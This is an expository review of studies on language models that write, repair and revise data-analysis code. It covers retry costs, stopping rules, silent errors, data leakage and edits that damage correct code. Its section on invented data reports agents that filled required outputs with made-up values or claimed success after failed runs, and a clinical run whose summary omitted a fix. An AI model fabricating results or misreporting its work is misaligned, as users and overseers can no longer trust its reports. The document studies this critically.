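Current systems make it harder to say what counts as one attempt, because an agent may run, inspect and change its code dozens of times before submitting anything. Alexander (2026), in *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, tested seven such models on complete projects. Each model chose a research question, found and analysed data, mostly with R scripts, and wrote a short paper. In the first session it could make up to 60 tool calls, such as running a command or writing a file.

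A second model then graded the project against 26 criteria. The first model received the scores, comments and a report of any failed scripts, and revised its project. Each of the 147 projects went through two revisions.

The first revision raised the average score by 13 percentage points and the second by 5. This resembles the curves for single programs, but the gains differed greatly between models. All 21 of Claude Opus 5.5's projects ran at the first submission, and revision raised its average score only from 92% to 95%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash went from 11 working projects to 20. It had reached the limit on tool calls in 18 of its 21 first sessions, so it may simply have needed more time to finish. In a separate test with one long session and no feedback, it scored 85%, compared with 86% after two rounds of feedback.

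More revision can also make a project worse. Gemini 3.8 Flash had 17 working projects at first and 12 at the end, and across all models 16 projects finished with a lower score than they started with. Small changes in score mean little, however. About half of the changes in the last round were no larger than the differences that appeared when the same grader rescored the same project.

### The cost of another attempt

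Later rounds of repair require more new programs for each problem they solve. In the Gemini 2.5 Flash example from MBPP, the first two rounds solved 72 problems with 127 new programs, or fewer than two per problem solved. The last two rounds solved five problems with 38 new programs, or nearly eight per problem solved.

Each attempt can also cost more than the one before. Many loops add every failed program and error message to the prompt, so the model has to read a longer text each time. If the first prompt has P tokens and each failed attempt adds A tokens, then n attempts require this many input tokens:

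```
n × P + A × n × (n - 1) / 2
```

With P = 1,000 and A = 1,500, five attempts require 20,000 input tokens and ten require 77,500. Doubling the limit on attempts nearly quadruples the largest possible input. Sending only the latest program and error, as Arimbur did, avoids most of this growth.

For a short script, repair attempts may still cost very little. Necula's 360 runs used 397 requests to Claude Sonnet 5 and cost about $6.48, less than two cents per request. Time can matter more, especially if every attempt reloads a large file or refits a model. LLMLOOP often took several minutes even on small test problems.

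Arimbur also found that repair used fewer tokens than resampling with Llama 3.3 70B (112,000 versus 231,000). But resampling drew five programs for every problem, while the repair loop stopped at the first correct one. Resampling could have stopped early too, so the comparison exaggerates how many tokens repair saves.

### When to stop or start again

The simplest stopping rule is a fixed limit. Two or three repairs are a reasonable default for ordinary scripts, since success rates level off around there in most measurements. The limit can be higher if the task is hard and there is a reliable test for a correct answer.

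A second rule is to stop repairing when the same error returns. The loop has to compare the full message and the line that failed, because two different errors can share an exception type. In one of Arimbur's examples, Llama 3.1 8B failed with AssertionErrors in three rounds before it solved the problem. On another problem, it produced AssertionErrors in all five attempts. A new error doesn't prove progress, since a model can alternate between faults.

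Zhang and Kothari describe a case in which a repeated-error rule would have saved most of the budget. DeepSeek-R1 submitted ten programs for one puzzle, all of which were too slow. Nine of them passed the same share of the test cases.

When a loop is stuck, it can restart with only the original question. Adnan and Kuhn developed a formula for when to do this. They assume that the benefit of repair falls exponentially:

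```
E(t) = E0 × exp(-λt)
```

If the effectiveness of repair attempts decays exponentially at rate λ, it drops by half after ln(2)/λ attempts and by 80% after ln(5)/λ. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, which gives 1.5 and 3.5 attempts. Rounded up, these values suggest restarting after two attempts if the threshold is a 50% drop, or after four if it is 80%.

Adnan and Kuhn tested both restart points with nine models on HumanEval, keeping the total at six attempts. Restarting at the later point improved all nine models' results. Restarting at the earlier point helped seven, including Llama 3.1 8B, which rose from 72.6% to 82.3%, while the other two each solved one fewer problem. The restart points came from results on the same benchmark, so they may work less well on other tasks.

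Restarting also removes the failed program from the prompt, which may help a model that keeps returning nearly the same code. LLMLOOP instead raises the temperature by 0.1 when errors persist, so that the next answer varies more. If the model is missing a fact about the data, neither method supplies it.

A loop should also save each version that passes its checks, as AIDE does when it submits its best-scoring script. If a later revision breaks the analysis, the system can return to the last version that worked.

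## How often is analysis code that runs still wrong?

In studies from 2026, the share of wrong results ranges from 2% to 76%. The studies differ in their models, tasks and definitions of a wrong result. In Necula's Eurostat experiment, between 21% and 65% of the programs that ran gave a wrong answer, depending on the prompt and the number of attempts.

Four other studies compared models' work with known results. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026) repeated an analysis of hospital data. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) checked database queries. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues, 2026) had models reanalyse published studies. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (Liu, Opsahl-Ong and colleagues, 2026)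 did the same with cancer research.

| Study | Model | What counts as wrong | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | a finished analysis with the wrong patients or the wrong main estimate | 12 of 17 |
| Dutta and Moharir | Claude Haiku 4.5 | a query that ran and returned a wrong answer | 58 of 82 to 64 of 84, depending on the prompt |
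| Holtdirk and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | a conclusion that differs from the published one | 20% of 169 studies |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | a published claim not reproduced because of the agent's own error | 48 of 2,190 |

### A clinical analysis with a known answer

The clinical study used records of 7,802 eyes treated for a retinal disease at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. The data came from a published paper whose R script is public, so the researchers could compare each run with a complete reference analysis. One question was how long eyes took to reach a visual acuity of at least 70 letters on an eye chart.

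Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran in three interfaces, ranging from an ordinary chat to an agent that could choose its own programming language. In nine runs, it received only the definitions of three outcomes and had to write its own analysis plan. In another nine, it received a detailed plan based on the paper's methods. In nine more, it only proposed research questions.

The main estimate was a hazard ratio, which compares how quickly an event occurs in different groups. In the published analysis, every five additional letters of starting acuity multiplied the rate at which eyes reached the goal by 1.434. The table shows how many runs came within 1% of this ratio and how many selected the right number of eyes.

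| Match with the published analysis | Definitions only | Detailed plan |
|---|---|---|
| Number of eyes and hazard ratio | 1 | 4 |
| Hazard ratio only | 6 | 0 |
| Number of eyes only | 1 | 3 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |
| Run did not finish | 0 | 1 |

Seven of the nine runs without a detailed plan analysed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978. Their code used a strict inequality such as `>` where the reference used `>=` or its equivalent, so it left out cases exactly on the boundary. The error could not be seen from the headline result, because the median time to reach the goal was 2.03 or 2.04 years in every finished run, whether or not the right eyes were in the analysis.

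The detailed plan fixed the boundary in almost every run, but the agent made a different mistake. It included the number of injections in the statistical model, despite an instruction in the plan to leave it out and an explanation of why. In four of the eight finished runs, the hazard ratio was between 1.22 and 1.26, while in the other four it hardly changed.

In one of these runs, the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one. The agent switched from R to Python and split the patients' follow-up into too many intervals, which produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. The concordance, a measure of how well a model ranks patients by outcome, rose from 0.749 to 0.867. The agent also reported in its summary that eyes with better acuity at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. This is the reverse of the published finding, and the agent called the result paradoxical.

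A good plan did not guarantee good code. The two best plans that the agent wrote itself led to the worst results. In one of these runs, the script crashed and the agent corrected and reran it, but did not mention the change in its summary.

This was a pilot study with one agent and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. The reference also had weaknesses, so a run could match it and still be open to criticism. When the researchers tested the published models, several variables violated an assumption of the method, and the original script did not account for patients who contributed more than one eye. None of the agent's initial runs tested the assumption, but 17 of 18 later runs did when the prompt asked for it.

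### Error or defensible choice?

A result can also differ from a published one without being wrong. An analyst makes an error by contradicting the instructions or the data, or by applying a method incorrectly. A choice is defensible if the instructions leave it open and competent analysts could reasonably disagree about it.

The clinical study contains both, and one case in between. Including the injections was an error because the plan ruled it out. Five runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter, which is unusual in eye research but equivalent to about 1.44 per five letters (1.075 to the fifth power). The strict inequality is harder to classify, because the researchers counted it as an error but attributed it to a prompt that didn't specify how to handle cases on the boundary.

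Defensible choices can reverse a conclusion. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), agents assigned different personas analysed the same data and often reached opposite conclusions. Yet 86% of their reports passed a review of their methods by an independent AI system, and 78% were approved by a majority of human experts. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) traced similar disagreements to decisions such as how many control variables to include, which kind of regression to fit and whether to pool the data over time.

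This makes it hard to infer an error rate from the reanalysis by Holtdirk and colleagues. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a claim from each of 180 studies in psychology, economics and political science, along with the study's paper and data. The model wrote and ran its own code in five separate runs per study. For 11 studies, no run produced a usable estimate.

The researchers converted the other results into Cohen's d, which expresses an effect in standard deviations. The model's average estimate was within 0.05 of the published one in only 24% of the 169 studies, and within 0.20 in 50%. But its conclusion matched the paper's in 80%. GPT-5.5 and the open-weight model GLM-5.1 did slightly better on all three measures.

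People who reanalysed some of the same studies also often got numbers that differed from the published ones. On 82 studies, the model came within 0.05 of the published effect in 40% and the human analysts in 28%. The model agreed with the published conclusion in 95%, compared with 83% for the humans. This doesn't show that the model is more accurate, because the human analysts were free to choose their own approach, while the prompt made the model follow the paper more closely. For some of the 169 studies, the original data were also unavailable, so the model analysed data from a later replication, in which the true effect may have been different.

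Across all models and prompts, 20 of 6,300 runs produced effects so implausibly large that they were plainly wrong. In nine of them, the model ran a Wilcoxon test, which ranks observations instead of averaging them, and mistakenly reported its statistic of 15 as a z-score, which was then converted to an effect of about 40,000 standard deviations. Holtdirk and colleagues noticed the error because the effect was absurdly large, but a similar mix-up that gave an effect of 0.4 would have passed their check.

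Liu and colleagues had an agent try to reproduce 2,190 claims from 20 papers based on SEER, a large American cancer registry, and sorted its failures by cause. A number counted as reproduced if it was within 5% of the published value. The agent reproduced 77.4% of the claims, came close on another 3.5% and failed on 420 (about 19%).

Of those 420 failures, 251 came from problems with the data, mostly because the records behind the paper were no longer available. The papers described the analysis too vaguely in 47 cases, and 28 involved software that the agent could only approximate. The agent itself was at fault in 48 cases, including 13 where it used the wrong group of patients. Another 20 were probably scoring mistakes, and 26 had no clear cause. Even if the agent caused all 26, its errors would account for only 74 of the 2,190 claims, or 3.4%.

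That is the lowest rate here, but the agent had a large advantage because it worked from the published paper, which contained both the methods and the results. If its first number didn't match the published one, it could look for the reason. A user with a new question has no published result to check against.

Defensible analysis choices also affected the conclusions less in these medical papers. Liu and colleagues changed individual decisions, such as which patients to include, and flagged a possible major change to the conclusion for 55 of 579 fully reproduced findings. Experts reviewed ten of the flagged cases, dismissed nine and left one for further review.

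### Right answers from wrong queries

An analysis can also give the right answer by accident. Suppose a user asks for last quarter's revenue without trial accounts, but the code doesn't exclude them. The total is still correct if no trial account generated revenue that quarter, but the same code will give a wrong total for any quarter in which one did.

Dutta and Moharir tried to measure how often this happens. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 one hundred database questions from the BIRD Mini-Dev benchmark. The model answered by writing queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving data from a database. An automatic checker compared the steps of each query, such as its filters, joins and groupings, with those of a reference query. The table gives the results for three prompts.

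| Prompt | Queries that ran | Right answers | Right answers whose query failed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the query | 84 | 20 | 11 |
| Summarise the steps first | 83 | 22 | 13 |
| Write a structured plan first | 82 | 24 | 11 |

About half of the right answers came from queries that failed the check, but the counts are small, and the 95% confidence interval for the first prompt runs from 32% to 77%. The checker also flags correct queries that take a different approach from the reference when it cannot establish that the two are equivalent, so the true share of accidental successes is probably lower.

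The checker also passes queries that don't give the right answer. With the first prompt, 39 queries passed, but only nine gave the right answer. Some of the other 30 may follow another reasonable reading of the question, and some may contain mistakes that the checker doesn't look for.

The low accuracy is partly due to the design. Dutta and Moharir deliberately used a simple set-up with a small model, and they warn against treating the scores as a measure of what models can do on BIRD. Even so, most queries that ran were wrong. Under each prompt, more than 80 ran and at most 24 answered the question.

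### Benchmark scores in late 2026

Stronger models do much better. KramaBench consists of questions about collections of data files from six fields, including archaeology, law and wildfire research. *Same Context, Different Agents* (October 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 82.4 out of 100 for its answers and GPT-6 Astra scored 81.0. Both models scored 93.1 on the wildfire questions but only 50 on archaeology.

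The same study used a language model to check how many of the steps that people had marked as important appeared in the models' code. It found 35.8% of the steps in Opus 5.5's code and 45.7% in GPT-6 Astra's. Code that lacks some of these steps may still be sound, since there is often more than one valid way to reach a result. But the low percentages show that a high score for answers is weak evidence that the code follows the analysis an expert had in mind.

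A model's score also depends on how much it reasons before answering. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data tasks from large companies, Opus 5.5 scored 27 points higher at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest. A user who chooses a faster or cheaper setting can't assume it will be as accurate as the best one.

New scores on DABStep, another benchmark for data analysis agents, have become harder to interpret. According to Adyen and Hugging Face's *DABStep Leaderboard*, the organisers have closed the validated ranking while they prepare a second version. Developers can still submit results and receive a score, but nobody now confirms how they obtained those results.

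An answer marked wrong on a benchmark may be a silent error, but the program may also have crashed, or the scoring may have rejected a correct result in an unexpected format, as happened with the labels in Necula's first Eurostat experiment. If the reference answers are right, the total points a model loses are roughly an upper limit on the points it loses to silently wrong answers on those tasks. This limit doesn't account for faulty code that produces the right answer.

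Benchmark questions also differ from the ones users ask. Benchmark designers need questions with one correct answer, so they try to remove ambiguity. A user's question may not specify which customers count as active or which date marks the start of treatment, and the model then has to guess. The same model could therefore have a higher error rate in everyday use than its benchmark scores suggest.

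### Data leakage

The rescaling mistake described earlier, a form of data leakage, takes only two lines of code. Here `X` contains the input columns for all the homes in a table of sales:

```
scaler = StandardScaler().fit(X)
X_train, X_test = train_test_split(scaler.transform(X))
```

The scaler subtracts each column's mean and divides by its standard deviation. Because the script computes both from the whole table, the test homes influence the numbers that the model sees during training. The correct version splits the table first and fits the scaler only on the training rows:

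```
X_train, X_test = train_test_split(X)
scaler = StandardScaler().fit(X_train)
X_train, X_test = scaler.transform(X_train), scaler.transform(X_test)
```

Both versions run without a warning. How much the first one distorts the accuracy depends on the data and the model. With m training rows and k test rows, the leak shifts the mean of a column by:

```
k / (m + k) × (test mean - training mean)
```

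If the script splits a large table at random, the two means are nearly equal. With 800 training rows and 200 test rows, they typically differ by about 1.6% of the column's standard deviation. With only eight training rows and two test rows, they differ by about 16%. The difference is also larger if the test rows come from a later period when values have risen. If the test rows make up a fifth of the table and their mean is two standard deviations above the training mean, the joint mean is 0.4 standard deviations above the training mean.

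Some models make the same predictions however the script shifts and scales the inputs. In ordinary linear regression, for example, the coefficients adjust to compensate. Predictions from models that compare distances between rows can change, but the difference is usually negligible with a large random split.

An imputer, which fills in missing values, also leaks very little if it uses the column's mean. It can leak a lot if it estimates missing values from other columns, including the one to be predicted. Suppose homes cost exactly €4,000 per square metre, and a test home that sold for €400,000 has no recorded area. If the script fills the gaps before it removes the price column, the imputer can calculate from the price that the home has 100 square metres. The model then predicts the price exactly, because the area it uses was calculated from that price.

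For a home that hasn't been sold yet, the imputer has no price to work from. It might fill in the average area, say 80 square metres, and the model would predict €320,000. That prediction would be off by €80,000, although the test would have shown no error.

Selecting columns can cause similar problems. If a table has thousands of columns and few rows, some columns will correlate with the price by chance. A script that uses all the rows to choose the most correlated columns favors those that also happen to correlate with the price in the test rows, so the test can show good accuracy even if no column is really related to the price.

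### CatDB's guarantee

Fathollahzadeh and colleagues say their system, CatDB, guarantees "no silent errors, unknowingly corrupting accuracy." They base this claim on the syntax check and trial run described earlier.

These checks can catch a pipeline that crashes, and very low accuracy might alert the user to some other faults. But they can't rule out leakage, because leakage inflates the accuracy that is supposed to confirm the pipeline's quality.

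*SEMPIPES* (Ovcharenko, Boehm and Schelter, 2026) lists three pipelines with leakage generated by CatDB and three by AIDE, the tree-search agent described earlier. All six come from CatDB's public repository. The CatDB examples are for the Airline, House-Sales and Financial datasets. Boehm also co-wrote the CatDB paper, so the criticism doesn't come only from outsiders.

The typical fault was joining the training and test rows before scaling or imputing them. This is common in Kaggle competition code, where participants receive the test inputs in advance and want the best score on that particular set. Ovcharenko and colleagues suspect that language models learned the practice from such code. It may be harmless in a competition, but a company predicting next year's sales doesn't yet have next year's data to include in this step.

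The six examples disprove an unconditional guarantee, but they don't show how common leakage is. Ovcharenko and colleagues call their inspection superficial and non-exhaustive, and did not measure how much the leaks changed the reported accuracy. CatDB doesn't always make this mistake. The example program in its paper keeps the training and test files separate and fits its imputer only on the training rows.

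### Why agreement between runs is weak evidence

Repeating an analysis and comparing the answers can catch errors that a single run doesn't reveal. This works well when errors are independent, because a model that is wrong in 30% of its runs would be wrong five times in a row only about 0.24% of the time.

But as with resampling, the average can hide differences between tasks. If the 30% comes from questions where the model gives the same wrong answer every time, all five runs will agree on that answer.

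Coding agents seem closer to the second case. In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix 50 real bugs from Python projects, including scikit-learn and Matplotlib. Each model tried every bug five times, starting from scratch each time. A fix counted as correct if it passed the project's own tests.

| Model | Runs that submitted a fix | Runs that passed the tests | Bugs with five submitted fixes, all wrong |
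|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 65% | 7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 |

For most bugs, either all five runs succeeded or none did. Even Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the four models, submitted wrong fixes in all five runs for seven bugs, while it fixed 27 every time. When its five runs had the same outcome, that outcome was therefore a wrong fix for about one bug in five. Current models would probably fix more of the bugs, but they could still repeat the same misreading on the rest.

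The wrong fixes for a bug also resembled each other. Mehta found that 36% to 67% of their code overlapped, depending on the model, compared with 5% to 10% for fixes to different bugs. Part of this gap is expected because two attempts at the same bug are likely to edit the same file. A comparison with correct fixes for the same bug would have better tested whether the model repeats one particular mistake.

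The clinical study shows the same pattern in data analysis. Of the nine runs without a detailed plan, seven selected 5,794 eyes and two selected the published 5,978, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong group of patients. The three runs in the Code interface also had nearly identical plans with the same gaps.

Runs of the same model can agree because of the model's habits, even when none of them contains an error. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) had agents reanalyse ten published studies in business and economics. The agents disagreed mainly on a few decisions, and each model family had a stable "empirical style". Five runs of one model may therefore all make the same defensible choice, and someone comparing them would not see that another choice would have changed the conclusion.

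Using different models helps somewhat, but they can share a misreading. Mehta's figures imply that 17 of the 19 bugs that GPT-5 consistently got wrong were also among the 33 that Llama 4 consistently got wrong. Eight bugs went unfixed by all four models in every run. Requiring GPT-5 and Claude to state their understanding of the bug before editing the code made little difference. GPT-5's success rate went from 44.4% to 46.0%, and Claude's stayed at about 65%.

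Disagreement is more informative because it shows that at least one run is wrong or that the question leaves a choice open, but it doesn't show which version to trust. In another of Mehta's experiments, the bug was fixed before the agent started, so the right response was to leave the code alone. All four models still changed it in 60% to 90% of their runs.

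## Do repairs introduce silent errors?

When a repair loop produces a wrong result, the error may have been in the first program or may have been introduced during repair. A loop can add silent errors by replacing a program that crashes with one that runs but gives wrong results, by removing an error message without fixing its cause, or by breaking code that was correct. Researchers have observed all of these, but have rarely measured how often each happens when a model repairs analysis code.

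### When a crash becomes a wrong answer

Suppose each attempt gives a correct result with probability c, a silently wrong one with probability s and a crash with probability x, so that c + s + x = 1. The loop accepts the first program that runs. It delivers a silent error on attempt j if the first j − 1 programs crash and the next one is wrong, which has probability x^(j−1) × s. Adding this up over k independent attempts gives:

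```
P(silent error)   = s × (1 + x + ... + x^(k-1)) = s × (1 - x^k) / (1 - x)
P(correct result) = c × (1 - x^k) / (1 - x)
```

Retries multiply the probabilities of a correct result (c) and a silent error (s) by the same factor, so the share of delivered results that are wrong stays at s / (c + s). The loop delivers more silent errors in total, but each delivered result is as reliable as before. Even when the repair itself works correctly, a user who would have seen a crash now sees a number that may be wrong.

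Necula's Eurostat experiment is a rough test of the formula. With metadata and a single attempt, 46 of the 90 runs gave a correct answer, 23 gave a silently wrong one and 21 produced no valid output. The table compares the formula's predictions for three attempts with the actual results when the system resent the question after a failure.

| | Correct | Silently wrong | No valid output |
|---|---|---|---|
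| One attempt | 51.1% | 25.6% | 23.3% |
| Three attempts, predicted | 65.8% | 32.9% | 1.3% |
| Three attempts, observed | 76.7% | 20.0% | 3.3% |

The observed results are much better than predicted, mainly because the resampling condition did better from the first attempt, probably by chance. Its first programs gave 59 correct answers and 15 silently wrong ones. From these figures, the formula predicts 79.3% correct and 20.2% silently wrong, close to the observed results.

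The formula works well here because most failures had little to do with the difficulty of the task. In the metadata condition, 15 of the 21 failures were rejected imports of `sys`, so a new program had about the usual chance of being correct. In the resampling condition, 10 of the 13 programs that ran after a retry were correct, compared with 59 of the 74 that ran on the first attempt.

If hard tasks cause most of the crashes, retries also make the average result less reliable. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are hard. An attempt at an easy task has an 80% chance of being correct, a 10% chance of being silently wrong, and a 10% chance of crashing. For a hard task, these chances are 20%, 30%, and 50%. With one attempt per task, the loop delivers a result for 70% of the tasks, and 29% of those results are wrong. Allowing up to three attempts raises these figures to 94% and 34%. Half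 of the results that needed a retry are wrong, because most of them come from hard tasks.

### Repairs that remove only the symptom

A repair can also make the crash disappear while leaving its cause in place. Suppose a survey stores four people's incomes as text, and the user asks for the average:

```
income = pd.Series(["40000", "52,000", "n/a", "28000"])
income.astype(float).mean()
```

The second line raises a ValueError because pandas cannot convert "52,000" to a number. Each of the following repairs runs without an error:

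```
pd.to_numeric(income, errors="coerce").mean()             # 34000
pd.to_numeric(income, errors="coerce").fillna(0).mean()   # 17000

no_commas = income.str.replace(",", "")
pd.to_numeric(no_commas, errors="coerce").mean()          # 40000
```

The first repair discards the income of 52,000 along with the "n/a" and averages the other two. The second replaces both with zero, as if two of the four people had no income. The last one removes the comma first, so it drops only the missing answer, and the three known incomes average 40,000.

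All three versions use `errors="coerce"`, which is a mistake only when it discards values that aren't really missing. An acceptance check that tests only whether the program ran, or whether it printed a single number, would accept both 17,000 and 40,000.

The discarded values are often not random. In the file of home sales used earlier, prices are in thousands of euros, so only those of a million euros or more contain a comma. Coercing that column would discard all of those prices, and the average would be too low however large the file was.

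A repair can hide the same fault by catching the exception and carrying on:

```
total, n = 0, 0
for value in income:
    try:
        total += float(value)
        n += 1
    except ValueError:
        pass
print(total / n)
```

This prints 34,000. If the two lines under `try` were swapped, the loop would count each person before trying to convert the income, and the result would be 17,000. Similarly, a script that loads twelve monthly files and skips any that raise an exception can report a yearly total with a month missing.

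Dropping the rows that caused the crash also removes data from other columns. If the survey also recorded age, a script that deletes the rows for the two people with unreadable incomes will compute the average age from only the other two.

In scikit-learn, a repair of this kind can cause data leakage. An encoder, which turns categories such as city names into numbers, normally raises a ValueError if the test rows contain a category that was not in the rows used to fit it. Fitting the encoder on all the rows stops the error but lets information from the test rows into the model.

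Repairs to database queries can also introduce silent errors. Shen, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding, Detecting, and Repairing Real-World In-Context-Learning-Based Text-to-SQL Errors*, point out that the database system SQLite treats a quoted column name as text if the column doesn't exist. A repair that puts quotes around a misspelled column name can therefore make a failing query run, but the query then uses the misspelled word instead of the data in the column.

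### Invented data

At worst, an agent removes a symptom by making up the result. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reproduce physics papers, reports that in several tasks the agent wrote a plausible simulation that crashed, failed to converge or ran too slowly. The agent then filled the required output files with fixed values, hand-fitted curves or the results of a much simpler formula, instead of looking for the cause. The files had the right format, but the data behind several key figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

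*PRBench* attributes this partly to the length of the runs. After many rounds of writing and debugging, an agent may drift from its original instructions and still follow only the requirement that the files exist. A check on the output's form encourages this, because an invented file passes it.

Other studies suggest that such behaviour is common when an agent cannot complete its task. *Failure as a Process* (2026), an analysis of command-line coding agents, found that the agent fabricated success in 26% of failed runs, starting at the point where the run could no longer recover. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) reports that invented or invalid experimental results appeared in about 80% of the cases inspected for MLR-Bench, an earlier benchmark of machine-learning research. These figures aren't rates for ordinary repair loops, because they describe whole projects and an agent can invent results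 for reasons other than a crash.

The wording of a prompt can make an agent less likely to report that a task is impossible. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested prompts that nudged agents towards the published results. Some of the tasks were impossible because the data or code was unavailable. Claude Code correctly reported this in 100% of these tasks with a neutral prompt and in 70% with the nudge. For Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the share fell from 90% to 60%.

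Over all tasks, however, both agents scored higher with the nudge (Claude Code went from 93.4% to 94.1% and Codex from 62.1% to 74.1%), so the overall score hid the change. Most repair prompts contain a similar nudge, since they ask for a working program and seldom mention that the correct answer may be that the data are missing.

### Revisions that damage correct code

A model can also break code that was correct. Many repair prompts, such as the one in CoLLM, ask for the complete program, so a model that fixes a crash in the last line can also change a filter near the top, perhaps without anyone comparing the two versions. A loop that responds only to crashes stops at the first program that runs, but agents that review or improve their own work also revise programs that already run.

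*If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026) measured this damage by having models repeatedly look for bugs in the same program. The study used 20 programming contest problems and 40 C++ solutions to each, some correct and some wrong. In every round, the model received only the current version and a warning that it might or might not contain bugs. The new version was then checked for correctness with hidden tests.

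The study tested two small models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model either returned the whole program or identified the most important bug and gave a find-and-replace edit of a few lines, depending on the format.

The table gives the repair rate, which is the percentage of wrong programs that a round makes correct, and the damage rate, which is the percentage of correct programs that a round makes wrong. The repair rates come from runs that began with a wrong program, and the damage rates from runs that began with a correct one.

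| Model and format | Repair, temperature 0 | Damage, temperature 0 | Repair, temperature 0.7 | Damage, temperature 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, find and replace | 2.3 | 29.3 | 0.7 | 21.6 |
| Gemini, whole program | 10.1 | 16.5 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| Qwen, find and replace | 0.4 | 42.4 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen, whole program | 1.9 | 9.9 | 0.1 | 1.6 |

In every row, a round was more likely to break a correct program than to fix a wrong one. Rewriting the whole program did much less damage than replacing a few lines. Wang-Lin and colleagues suggest that a model that rewrites everything can keep the logic consistent, while a small edit may require another elsewhere.

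The rates are averages over all rounds, so they aren't directly comparable between the two temperatures. Runs at temperature 0 stopped as soon as a program reappeared, while runs at 0.7 could continue for 100 rounds.

### Edit cycles

At temperature 0, a model that receives the same program gives the same answer, so if a revision restores an earlier version, the loop repeats the same edits forever. Wang-Lin and colleagues found many such cycles, especially with the find-and-replace format.

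In one of them, Gemini changed the line `q *= l - k + 1` to `q *= l - k`, then changed it back in the next round. Each edit came with an explanation of why the current line was wrong, but the first explanation supported including the `+ 1` that the edit removed, and the second supported leaving out the `+ 1` that the edit restored.

Some cycles alternated between correct and wrong versions. If the loop stops after a fixed number of rounds, that number determines whether the user receives a correct or a wrong version. The models in this experiment never saw earlier versions, so they couldn't detect that they were repeating them. A program that stores each version can detect a repeat without a language model.

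Wang-Lin and colleagues also examined the numbers Qwen computes internally as it processes a program, and found a pattern that tracks whether the model classifies the code as buggy. When they suppressed this pattern, the model stopped editing, so it broke no correct programs but also repaired no wrong ones.

The rates in this experiment probably overstate the danger for data analysis today. Both models are small and date from 2024 and 2025. The programs were contest solutions of about 40 lines, and the models had no problem description, test result or error message to help them find bugs. A model can better identify correct code, and leave it alone, when it has a description of what the code should compute. But stronger models also make unnecessary changes. In Mehta's experiment with bugs that someone had already fixed, all four models still edited the code in most runs. In Alexander's tests,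 some data science projects scored lower after two revisions.

### When revision does more harm than good

Whether an extra round of revision pays off depends on how many programs are already correct. Let p be the share of correct programs before the round, α the repair rate and β the damage rate. The round fixes (1 − p) × α of the programs and breaks p × β, so it raises accuracy only if:

```
p < α / (α + β)
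```

Shen and colleagues tested five ways to repair database queries that GPT-3.5 had written for the BIRD benchmark, 690 of which were wrong. One method revised a query only if it failed to run, returned nothing or returned a missing value. It fixed 75 queries and broke four. The other four methods asked the model to rewrite every query. Each fixed 137 to 161 queries but broke 47 to 55.

One of the methods that rewrote every query also told the model which columns contained the values in the query. It fixed 161 of the 690 wrong queries (23.3%) and broke 8.1% of the correct ones. At those rates, it would break more queries than it fixed once more than about 74% of the first drafts were correct. The method that revised only suspicious queries fixed 10.9% and broke about 0.6%, which raises the break-even point to about 95%. A more accurate model would have different rates, but the comparison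 shows why a loop should have a reason to revise a program, since blanket revision puts more correct programs at risk as first drafts improve.

Extra information in the repair prompt sometimes led the model to break a correct query. One such query counted club members living in the state of Maryland. The repair prompt included the fact that "Maryland" also appears in the column of city names, and the model changed the condition from state to city, producing a query that ran but answered a different question.

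Shen and colleagues also found that failed repairs of simple errors often turned them into errors that were harder to detect. A misunderstood question, for example, is harder to detect than a missing column because it doesn't stop the query from running.

A repair can fix a real bug and still break nearby code. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025) describes a program that reads position records from a stream of bytes. The program only needed to check that two bytes remained before it read a status value, but the model added six checks. One of them could make the program skip reading the device's time without moving past its bytes. The program would then read part of the time as the status and produce a wrong record. The tests still passed because none covered an incomplete message.

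### Are repaired programs wrong more often?

The most direct evidence would compare programs that ran on the first attempt with programs that ran only after a repair. Very few studies report this comparison, and for most that come close, the reader has to calculate the figures from other counts.

Necula's Eurostat experiment is the clearest example in data analysis. In the condition with error messages, 70 programs ran at the first attempt, and 15 of them (21%) were silently wrong. Another 20 ran after a repair, and 6 of these (30%) were silently wrong. The difference is about 9 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −14 to 31. An experiment would need about 400 programs in each group to reliably detect a true difference of this size.

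In a larger comparison using database queries, *How far do on-premises open LLMs get on Text-to-SQL?* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) gave several open-weight models all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set. If a query failed to run, the model received the error message and had up to two chances to repair it.

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B's first query failed on 114 questions. Repairs produced correct answers to 26 of them, which raised the model's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. Another 24 still failed after repair, so about 64 ran but returned a wrong answer. Repair therefore introduced between two and three of these silent errors for each correct answer gained.

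The next table shows these comparisons. The last row uses the chart experiment by Ni and colleagues, where "wrong" means GPT-4o scored the chart below 75.

| Experiment | Wrong among programs that ran first time | Wrong among programs that ran after a retry |
|---|---|---|
| Necula, with error messages | 15 of 70 (21%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Necula, question resent | 15 of 74 (20%) | 3 of 13 (23%) |
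| Beskorovainyi, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | about 576 of 1,412 (41%) | about 64 of 90 (71%) |
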